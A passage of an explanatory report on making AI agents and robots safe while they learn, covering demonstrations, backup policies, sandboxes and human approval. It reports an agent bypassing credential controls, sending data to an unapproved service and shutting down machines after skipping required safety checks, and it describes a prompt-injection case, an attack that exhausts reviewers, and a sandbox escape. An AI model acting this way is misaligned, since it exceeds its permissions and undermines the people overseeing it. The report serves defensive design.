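
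The guarantee depends on whether those mistakes can be corrected. Suppose the copy errs at rate ε in the states it visits itself, and the expert could recover from any one mistake at an extra cost of at most u. The expected extra cost is then at most uTε. In the example above, this bound is 0.1 if u is 1, but it is 10 again if recovery is impossible and u is 100.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. Ordinary copying didn't improve with more laps from a human driver, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. They saw the same problem in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The ordinary copy often got stuck against obstacles and had no example of how to get free.

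The kart could learn this way because the game put it back on the track after every fall. To collect the same data with a real robot, engineers would have to let an unreliable copy of the expert control it. DAgger reduces the danger by letting the expert share control in the early rounds, but the robot still needs a trusted region before training starts, such as a cage or an expert who can always take over in time.

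The quadratic bound can also overstate the error of ordinary copying, because it holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can reduce ε. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state and its policy is one of M candidates. The program chooses any candidate that agrees with the expert throughout n recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than a fraction q of runs passes this test with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate departs from the expert in at most a fraction ln(M/δ)/n of runs. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 1 percent.

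This formula doesn't include the length of the task, so the expected extra cost grows in proportion to T. For 100 steps it is at most about 1, without any further help from the expert. But this holds only if one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. The program in the racing game steered by a weighted sum of pixel values, which probably can't reproduce a human driver however many laps it is trained on. Before engineers put a copy in the starting set, they need to test it in the states it reaches by itself.

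### Inferring a safe set from demonstrations

A copy is also of little use for tasks that nobody demonstrated. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use demonstrators who had different goals but respected the same limits to try to infer which policies are safe. For example, some drivers at an intersection turn left and others turn right, but they all keep their distance from other cars.

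The method describes each policy by its *features*, which are the average totals, over a run, of quantities the designer chooses. The main assumption is that harm is linear in the features, so each safety limit puts a ceiling on a weighted sum of them. The program is not given the weights or the ceilings.

Suppose the robot arm has two features, shaking and motor heating. Demonstrator A scores (1, 0.2) and demonstrator B scores (0.2, 1). The arm is safe as long as the two numbers add up to no more than 1.3, but the program doesn't know this. Both demonstrators are safe because their scores add up to 1.2. If the arm tosses a coin before each run to choose between A and B, its average features are (0.6, 0.6), which also add up to 1.2. An unequal mixture gives the same sum. In general, if two policies each keep a weighted sum of features within a limit, any mixture of them does too. The program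 can therefore trust every mixture of safe demonstrations without knowing the limits.

Mixing policies is different from averaging their actions. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, choosing between the two drivers by coin toss is safe, but averaging their steering sends the car into the tree. Any policy whose average features match those of a mixture also counts as safe, but only in terms of average cost, as with Bura and colleagues' baseline.

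Now suppose someone adds a third demonstration, C = (1, 1), and wrongly labels it safe. Its sum is 2. If the arm follows C in a share p of its runs and A in the rest, the sum is

1.2 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 1.2 + 0.8p

This exceeds 1.3 when p is greater than 0.125, so any mixture of A and C with more than 12.5 percent C is unsafe. The program would accept all of these unsafe mixtures, including C alone. On a graph of the two features, the mixtures of A and B form a line, and adding C turns it into a triangle. About 77 percent of the triangle's area is over the limit. If faster work causes more shaking and heating, a program searching for the fastest policy in the triangle will choose C.

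### Why successes do not show where danger begins

Even when every label is correct, the system can't infer from A and B that the limit is 1.3, because an arm with a limit of 1.2 or 10 could have produced the same two demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that for any policy outside the set of mixtures, there are goals and limits under which every demonstrator behaved as well as possible but that policy is unsafe. The set of mixtures is therefore the largest set that the demonstrations alone can justify.

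This excludes even a policy with features (0.5, 0.5), which shakes and heats the arm less than an equal mixture of A and B. The demonstrations don't show that less shaking and heating is safer. If the second feature measured grip force, too little would drop the load. Engineers could use their own knowledge that both quantities are harmful to add the policy to the trusted region.

Demonstrations reveal more about the limits when the demonstrators had reasons to approach them. Lindner and colleagues prove that the set of mixtures will contain the best safe policy for a new goal of a similar kind, given enough demonstrators who pursue varied goals nearly as well as the limits allow. But most people leave a margin, and someone who drives at 80 kilometres per hour on a road where 120 would be safe does not show where the danger starts.

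The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-way intersection. It learned from cars turning left and right and planned how to drive straight on. Whenever it found a policy within its inferred limits, that policy was safe. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. With a small safe set, the planner sometimes found no suitable policy and used a default controller that kept the car still before the intersection. For comparison, the researchers tried *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the demonstrators' goals. This method mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and followed other cars too closely.

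The researchers had generated these demonstrations under known limits, so none came from careless drivers. The features already included signals for crashing and leaving the road, so the program didn't have to discover which dangers mattered. Lindner and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs safe demonstrations and suitable features.

### A cautious backup policy from a simulator

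A simulator can provide the failures that demonstrations leave out, since a simulated crash does no damage. Engineers can train a cautious policy in simulation, then use it as a backup while the real system learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER that works this way. SOOPER can also use a backup policy trained on recorded data, with a penalty for entering situations that the data don't cover.

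The backup policy has to be safe in the real world, where it has never run. SOOPER therefore assumes a limit on the gap between the simulator and reality. For every state and action, the engineers specify how far the simulator's prediction of the next state could be from the truth, and every possible world within that distance counts as plausible. SOOPER assumes that the real world is one of these, and that the backup policy keeps its expected cost within a fixed budget in all of them.

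Suppose the simulator predicts that braking will slow a car by 0.5 metres per second over some short interval, and the engineers set the possible error at 0.1. The backup policy must then stay within the budget if the true figure is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If the track is wet and the true figure is 0.3, it falls outside the plausible range and the guarantee no longer holds. A wider range makes this less likely but requires a more cautious policy, and if the range is too wide, there may be no policy that satisfies the budget in every plausible world. Engineers have to set the range from measurements of the real system or from their own judgement, because the simulator can't supply its own error.

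Wendl and colleagues' proof also assumes that, from every state, the backup policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. A backup that is safe from the usual starting position but handles emergencies poorly would not meet this assumption.

### How SOOPER decides when to switch

While the real system runs, a second policy proposes actions, and SOOPER checks each one before the system takes it. SOOPER adds the cost accumulated so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the system takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the sum is below the budget, the system takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts instead. The full rule gives less weight to later costs.

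SOOPER learns a model of the real system from its runs. Its pessimistic estimate is the cost that the model predicts plus a penalty that increases with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already accumulated a cost of 6. For the next action, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and the penalty is 1.5. The total is 10.5, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over. After more runs, the model has improved and the penalty for the same action is 0.5. The total is now 9.5, so the car may take the action. The backup policy is the starting set, and the trusted region grows from it as the model's uncertainty shrinks.

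García and Fernández's program hands over control whenever a state is unfamiliar. SOOPER can enter unfamiliar states, and states that the backup policy would avoid, if its pessimistic cost estimate fits within the budget. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

The second policy learns in simulated runs of the learned model, where it is free to try dangerous actions. A simulated run ends when the switching rule would call the backup policy, and the second policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there on. If the backup would earn 20 and the second policy can earn 35 within the budget, the second policy learns to avoid calling the backup. It also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so that the real runs collect data that can enlarge the trusted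 region.

ActSafe, an earlier algorithm by As and colleagues, spends a fixed number of episodes enlarging its safe set before it turns to the task, whereas SOOPER works on the task from the beginning. Wendl and colleagues prove a limit on the total performance SOOPER loses while learning, and under their conditions the average loss per episode approaches zero.

### What the SOOPER experiments found

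Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, after training the backup policy in a deliberately altered version of each. They compared it with three other methods that started from the same policy, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training in all five tasks, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed within the budget.

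They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, the car learned to get roughly twice the backup policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered. In one test, they halved the size of the target that a simulated robot had to find. Versions that had a safe backup but learned the task from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes. A version that started with the policy trained on the larger target, but used simple braking as its backup, met the safety limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A good backup policy therefore gives the learner useful knowledge of the task as well as protection. When the researchers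 let simulated runs continue past the point where the backup would take over, the system's level of unsafe behavior stayed high in two tasks, because nothing taught it to avoid triggering the backup.

SOOPER also stayed within the budget when one of its assumptions didn't hold. The proof assumes a particular kind of random noise, but the researchers added a different kind to the system's actions, of up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The backup policies had trained without this noise.

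These are strong results for a policy trained in the wrong environment, but they don't confirm the assumption about the simulator gap. The researchers created the mismatch themselves in the simulated tasks, whereas an engineer with a new robot has to estimate it. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and they could all be wrong in the same way. The budget limits average cost, which is reasonable for a model car that sometimes touches a tyre but much less so for an arm working beside a person. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work the harder problems of keeping particular states safe with high probability and learning in a single run without resets.

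### Learning permissions from a user's past decisions

The requests that a user has approved or refused give a coding agent a record of acceptable behaviour. A program can use this record to predict the user's answer to the next request and so ask fewer questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide whether an agent may access their data, and trained a model to predict those decisions. People's decisions varied with the context of the communication, but within a context each person was fairly consistent and tended to agree with others.

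The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 percent of those where it was highly confident. With no history from the user, it predicted 66.9 percent correctly, and one to four past decisions improved accuracy by 10.8 percent. Other people's choices can therefore supply a rough starting set for a new user, and a few of that user's own decisions can improve it.

Even 94.4 percent accuracy is low for an agent that acts many times without asking. If each confident prediction had an independent 5.6 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 predictions would be 68 percent. Accuracy also treats wrong refusals and wrong permissions as equally bad, although a wrong refusal may only delay the user by a few seconds and a wrong permission may expose private files. A correct prediction is also not authorisation unless the user has allowed the program to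 answer for them.

*Hedwig* (2026), by Shukla and colleagues, applies the idea to a coding agent that works from the command line. The agent records which commands the developer approves or rejects, how they edit its proposals and how they correct its plans. It uses this record to write and update plain-text policies that determine when and how often it asks for help. A developer could read and correct these policies more easily than the numbers inside a prediction model. Shukla and colleagues describe Hedwig as a working prototype and have not yet tested it in user studies.

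An approval is also weaker evidence than a demonstration, because a person can approve a request without looking at it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Like the mislabelled demonstration C, a hasty approval will lead the agent to treat similar actions as permitted.

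Unlike a set of safe demonstrations, refusals give the agent examples from outside the boundary. But the agent still has to work out what the person was refusing. A developer might stop the agent from deleting a folder because another program is using it at that moment, or because the agent should never delete anything there. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let people say whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach.

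## Can a sandbox make the first actions safe?

A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary on what an agent's actions can touch. Demonstrations and past approvals are evidence about particular actions, but a sandbox doesn't depend on such evidence, because the boundary applies whatever the agent decides to do. If everything inside the boundary is replaceable, the agent can start with any action, without anyone certifying each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this as a change from asking permission for each action to setting boundaries in advance.

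The two-environment argument still applies inside a sandbox, but the sandbox's boundary limits the damage a wrong choice can do. If the agent has to wipe one of two databases, and both are copies that take ten minutes to restore, the worst outcome is a ten-minute delay.

Training a model to avoid an action gives a weaker assurance than having the operating system block it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that trained restraint holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the context. If a model refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1 percent it doesn't refuse. An operating system can block every write outside a folder, provided that its code works and someone has configured it correctly.

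### Five boundaries and one download

Suppose a user asks the coding agent to add a chart to a web page, and the project has no library for drawing charts. The agent has to download a package, a bundle of other people's code, from a public registry. Installing the package can run some of that code immediately, and the code may be faulty or malicious.

A sandbox can restrict commands to writing only in the project folder. The installer then can't delete the user's photographs or change the programs that start at login. It can still ruin anything in the project, including work the user hasn't yet saved to the project's history. If the sandbox doesn't also restrict reading, the installer can read private files elsewhere on the machine.

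With no network access, the installer can't send those files anywhere, but the agent can't download the package either. The user can allow access to the registry alone, which keeps the installer from contacting other machines, but a malicious package can still come from the registry itself. Data can also leave through a permitted site that accepts uploads, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create this risk.

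The installer may start other programs, so the limits have to cover those too. Limits on processes can also cap memory and running time, and stop everything when the task ends. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, runs each tool call in a new process and afterwards ends every process started during the call. But a sandbox only limits what happens during a run. The chart library stays in the project, and when the user later runs the web page's code outside the sandbox, the library has whatever access the user has.

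*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to a service. If the sandbox contains none, the installer can't steal any. But some companies keep their packages in a private registry that requires a credential. A token that only allows downloads and expires within an hour limits what a thief could do, though the thief could still copy the company's private packages before it expires.

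Finally, an agent that rents servers or calls paid services can run up a large bill without touching a forbidden file. Suppose the spending cap is $50, the agent can spend $2 a minute, and the billing system reports spending five minutes late. The agent could spend another $10 before the report catches up, so the provider must stop it when reported spending reaches $40. Even then, 100 agents with a $50 cap each could together spend $5,000. Limits on the rate of actions such as sending email also add up over time, so a limit of ten messages an hour still allows 240 a day.

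File and network restrictions work best together. An agent can leak a secret only if it can both read the secret and send it out, so blocking either step prevents the leak. Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it has both restrictions.

### What Claude Code and Codex block by default

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both rely on the operating system to enforce their sandboxes. The table compares Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in October 2026, with the sandbox in the local version of Codex, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described it in June 2026.

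| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox before the user changes any settings | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | No sites until someone allows them | Off |
| Protected files inside the project | Files from which Claude Code loads settings and code | The project's history and Codex's own settings |

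Anthropic protects the settings files because a command that could edit them could grant itself more permissions. But even with the sandbox on, a command in Claude Code can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access to them. OpenAI also lets Codex users make chosen files unreadable.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do the servers and scripts that users add. Anthropic tells users to run the whole program in a container or similar enclosure to put all of these behind one boundary.

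Approval settings are separate from the sandbox. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. If a user makes Codex read-only and tells it never to ask, it works without interruption but can't change a file. An agent that has no sandbox but must ask before every command can do anything the user agrees to. Claude Code offers two modes with the same sandbox, one that runs most sandboxed commands without asking and one that keeps the usual prompts.

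Approvals can also weaken a sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. If the user has already granted a standing permission for that command, it runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users who want a fixed boundary can turn these retries off.

### Fences, force limits and tethers

Robots have physical versions of these boundaries. ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for industrial robot installations, applies from a robot's installation to its removal (ISO, 2025). A summary in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists fences around the work area, restricted spaces, limits on motion and speed, and minimum distances between robots and people.

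A fence lets the robot arm test any gain without endangering the people outside, but the arm can still shake itself apart. Replacing a broken gearbox may take weeks, whereas a software team can replace a ruined copy in minutes. An arm behind a fence may therefore still need a cautious search method such as SafeOpt.

Some robots have to work without a fence. According to IBF Solutions, the standard now includes the rules for these robots, which used to be in a separate document. One method is to monitor the distance to people and stop the robot if anyone comes too close. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake steadily to a stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm covers 0.3. The arm must start to react when the person is at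 least 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error.

Another method is to limit the robot's power and force, so that contact does little harm. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. The companion standard for the robots themselves, ISO 10218-1:2025, has a separate class for very weak robots, and ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that it specifies a test of their maximum force. But even a weak arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. The US version of the standards now uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot" to emphasise the whole collaboration between person and machine, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025).

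Mobile robots need other boundaries. A drone on a 10-metre tether can't reach a crowd 15 metres from the anchor unless the line or the anchor fails. A driverless shuttle may instead rely on software to keep it inside a mapped area. This works only if the shuttle's position estimate is accurate and it brakes in time. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop. If its position estimate could be wrong by 2 metres, it must start braking at least 12 metres before the edge. The boundary also doesn't protect pedestrians inside the area.

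### What Microsoft changed around its agent

Azure SRE Agent is harder to confine than a coding agent because it could damage the live systems it is supposed to repair. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe how four mistakes, none involving an attacker, led the company to redesign the agent's environment.

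In an early test, the agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent obtained and stored new tokens itself, bypassing the system meant to control its credentials. In another case, it had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free public service. It also found a customer's credential in some code, copied it into its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent recalled an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown.

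Microsoft responded by separating the agent's reasoning and control software from its commands, which now run in a *microVM*. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Containers share the host's kernel, and the engineers wanted stronger separation for model-written code. Inside the microVM, the agent can install programs and change files, but it can't reach the software that enforces policy and issues credentials. The new design also blocks outgoing connections by default, so the agent can no longer send an image to an unapproved service.

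The microVM doesn't hold real credentials either. When a tool needs one, it receives a placeholder, which a proxy outside the microVM replaces with a short-lived credential as the request goes out. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a placeholder for updating one repository can't be used to update another.

This arrangement protects the credentials that tools use to log in, but tools can still return other secrets as ordinary data, as happened with the customer's credential. Microsoft is testing a filter to remove such secrets before the model reads them, though it can remove only those it recognises.

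None of these measures would have prevented the wrongful shutdown, because the agent used a permitted route and had the authority to shut machines down. Microsoft has gone back to checking such actions individually. The agent can read freely, a person must approve each change, and the system blocks deletions. The engineers are also building an automatic check that would let some low-risk changes through.

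### When useful work needs the blocked access

The main objection to sandboxes is that useful work often needs the access they remove. In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation.

Some developers give up on sandboxes. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people before building a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Of the 68 who used such agents, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Six of the seven who stopped thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

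The survey reported the practical difficulties of current and former users together, so it doesn't show which ones made people stop using sandboxes. Of these 33 people, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked having to set everything up from scratch, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Among those who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, so inconvenience explains only part of the low use.

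Prasakis found participants for this informal survey through his own contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, and he expects sandboxes to be less common among developers in general. Seven of the people who said they didn't use a sandbox considered built-in sandboxing sufficient, so some of them may have had an agent with a sandbox built in.

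One reply to the objection is to give the agent a disposable copy of what it needs. According to *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, the software company Replit responded to an incident with its agent by automatically separating development databases from live ones. A copy protects the original from deletion, but a copy of customers' records still contains their private details, so the agent also needs restricted network access. The copy must also behave like the original, just as a simulator must match reality. SideKernel's virtual machines are temporary, but they give the agent access to the user's actual project folder. Prasakis accepts that the agent could destroy anything in that folder, because users expect to work on their real files.

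Developers can also let the agent do the work but delay its effects. OpenAI recommends that Codex work on a separate branch, a parallel version of the project, with frequent commits (saved versions) so that users can undo its changes in small steps. The agent can finish the chart there, and the live website stays the same until someone merges the branch. Whoever merges it has to examine the new library as well as the agent's code, because both will then run outside the sandbox.

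Another option is to separate the stages that need different kinds of access. Codex's cloud version starts with a setup stage that has network access and can use secrets. It installs the packages the user specified, removes the secrets, and then starts the agent, which is offline unless the user allows otherwise. This solves the chart problem if the user knows beforehand which library the agent will need. Microsoft's agent comes with more than 700 preinstalled Python packages and can't add arbitrary ones, although administrators can add packages to its starting image.

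An agent that discovers a need during the task can receive narrow, temporary access. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can list the sites a command needs, and approval opens them for that command only. A speaker named Jain proposed a similar approach for searching workplace messages (AI Engineer, 2026). A separate sandbox would run the search and have access only to conversations about the incident under investigation.

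A sandbox enforces whatever limits it receives, even if they are wrong, so someone still has to decide how narrow the access should be. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in a project's issue tracker. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. But these limits become clear only when the user states the task, and they change if the user asks for a summary of the issue instead.

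These replies work well for most coding, where someone can inspect the agent's result later. They help much less when the task is to restart a live server, pay an invoice or write to a customer. The agent can rehearse such actions on a copy, but it eventually has to take the real one, and someone or something has to judge whether that action is acceptable.

### Checking the boundary before a run

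A sandbox protects only if its boundary exists as described, and the description can be wrong. In 2026, for example, test environments turned out to be connected to the real internet. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or the operating system doesn't support it. Users can change a setting so that the program doesn't start in those cases.

Documentation may not match the installed version either. Microsoft's engineers wrote in August 2026 that their agent's outgoing connections were blocked by default. In June, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* had listed unrestricted internet access as the default and recommended routing production traffic through the customer's own network. Even with that routing, traffic from some add-ons went over the public internet. Microsoft may have changed the default between June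 and August, but a customer should check which one applies.

The most direct way to check a sandbox is to try something harmless that it should block. Anthropic instructs users to have the agent try to create an empty file in the home folder. The agent has to run the command because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox. OpenAI provides a command that runs any other command inside Codex's sandbox. Users can test the network limit by requesting a harmless page from a site that isn't on the allowed list. They should also request it from outside the sandbox to make sure the site isn't down.

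Engineers can put a fake password in a protected file to test whether commands can read it, and set a one-dollar cap to test whether spending stops there. For a robot arm, they can open the gate while the arm moves slowly and measure how far it travels before it stops.

The tests also have to cover the agent's other tools. Microsoft's engineers recently found that after they blocked an action in one tool, their agent could still take it with another. When they review a design, they now ask whether the agent could achieve the same effect another way, and whether it can inspect or change the systems that supply its tools, permissions and credentials.

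Such tests can reveal a missing or badly configured boundary, but they are unlikely to find an unknown flaw in the sandbox software. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that escaped its sandbox by exploiting several flaws. Users can reduce the possible damage by keeping valuable data and powerful credentials off the machine. They also need to repeat the tests after every update or settings change, because a new version may have different defaults.

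## Can human approval supply the starting set?

The simplest way to judge an action whose effects no sandbox can contain is an *approval gate*, a point at which the agent must stop until a person allows or refuses the action. With a gate on nearly everything, the starting set is almost empty. The agent may take a few harmless steps by itself, such as reading the project's files, and each approval adds one action for one use. (An answer such as "don't ask again" turns the approval into a standing rule.)

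Coding agents differ in when they ask for human approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rules that six of them apply to their built-in file tools. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor changed it without asking. Outside the project, Cursor still didn't ask, and Gemini CLI and Copilot refused access altogether.

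An approval gate avoids the problem in the two-environment argument only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. If the coding agent asks to wipe one of its two unlabelled databases, a developer who remembers which one holds the customers' records makes the step safe, but the chance of disaster stays at one half if the developer clicks "Yes" without knowing.

Approval therefore depends on the person understanding what the action will do, paying attention when the request arrives, and approving the same action that then runs.

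### What a request leaves out

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could be made to do so. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough to judge the action. The reports cover only problems that people chose to publicise, so they don't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

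A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation. Approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the approver can't see in the request.

Sometimes even a complete description of an action is not enough for a person to judge it, because the harm comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The user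 has to know how the agent made the file to see that the request breaks the instruction. Moldovan and Abbeel's point that single actions can't be labeled "safe" applies to the person approving them as much as to the agent.

People may also disagree about which requests are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label the same 125 agent actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labelled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but each approval still reflects one person's tolerance for risk.

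### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that automated review would become Claude Code's default, it published the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the request didn't run that command, because only the text had changed.

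The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer judged the same commands and blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
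|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have blocked 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding the person would therefore have raised detection by 0.6 percentage points over the automated reviewer alone, and would have required a person to answer every request.

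The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If they had done as well on these commands as they did overall, they would have caught about 16. These commands were apparently harder for people too, so the testers were a weak backup for the reviewer on them.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is *approval fatigue*, the tendency of people who receive many requests to stop examining them. But fatigue explains only part of the testers' low block rate, since even early in a session they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

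The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to every developer. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Someone responsible for a company's database would probably read a request to delete it more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product against the practice it wanted to replace. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and the results don't show how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer would have blocked.

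Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

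### How attention runs out

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. But the rarity of danger also makes review harder, since a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

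Turan uses a simple model to show how this can make extra requests harmful. The person reviews perfectly up to some capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. Suppose the capacity is 25 requests, and an attacker has the agent make 44 harmless requests before requesting approval for a malicious command. The malicious request is the 45th, 20 past the person's capacity, so the person approves it with probability 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

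Without an attacker, the same model gives a trade-off between asking about too few actions, which lets dangerous ones run without review, and asking about too many, which makes the person stop noticing them. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about every action, and 42 percent got through when it asked about 64 percent of actions. Turan assumed the shape of the decline in attention instead of measuring it, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to estimate how many requests a real person can handle. The model also overestimates reviewers, since Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in a session.

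In the October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, 107 of the 115 developers surveyed answered the questions about permissions. They could choose several answers, and 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 interviewees complained that constant approval defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they would read nothing and just test the result.

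About 77 percent of the respondents also said they check requests more carefully if the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so if a request is unexpected. If these answers are accurate, experienced users of a familiar tool should do better than Anthropic's testers. But people may not know how carefully they read, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who became less careful is probably higher than the third who admitted it.

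Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers to test whether those who carefully review the code their agents write are also careful when approving their agents' actions. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing live systems. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 percent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

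Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than others did for six of the seven types.

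These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible. The 61 percent counts anyone who often approved even one of the seven types of action at a glance. The share was lower for individual types, ranging from 21 percent for reading secrets to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Still, 21 percent is a high rate for reading secrets, because nobody can undo it.

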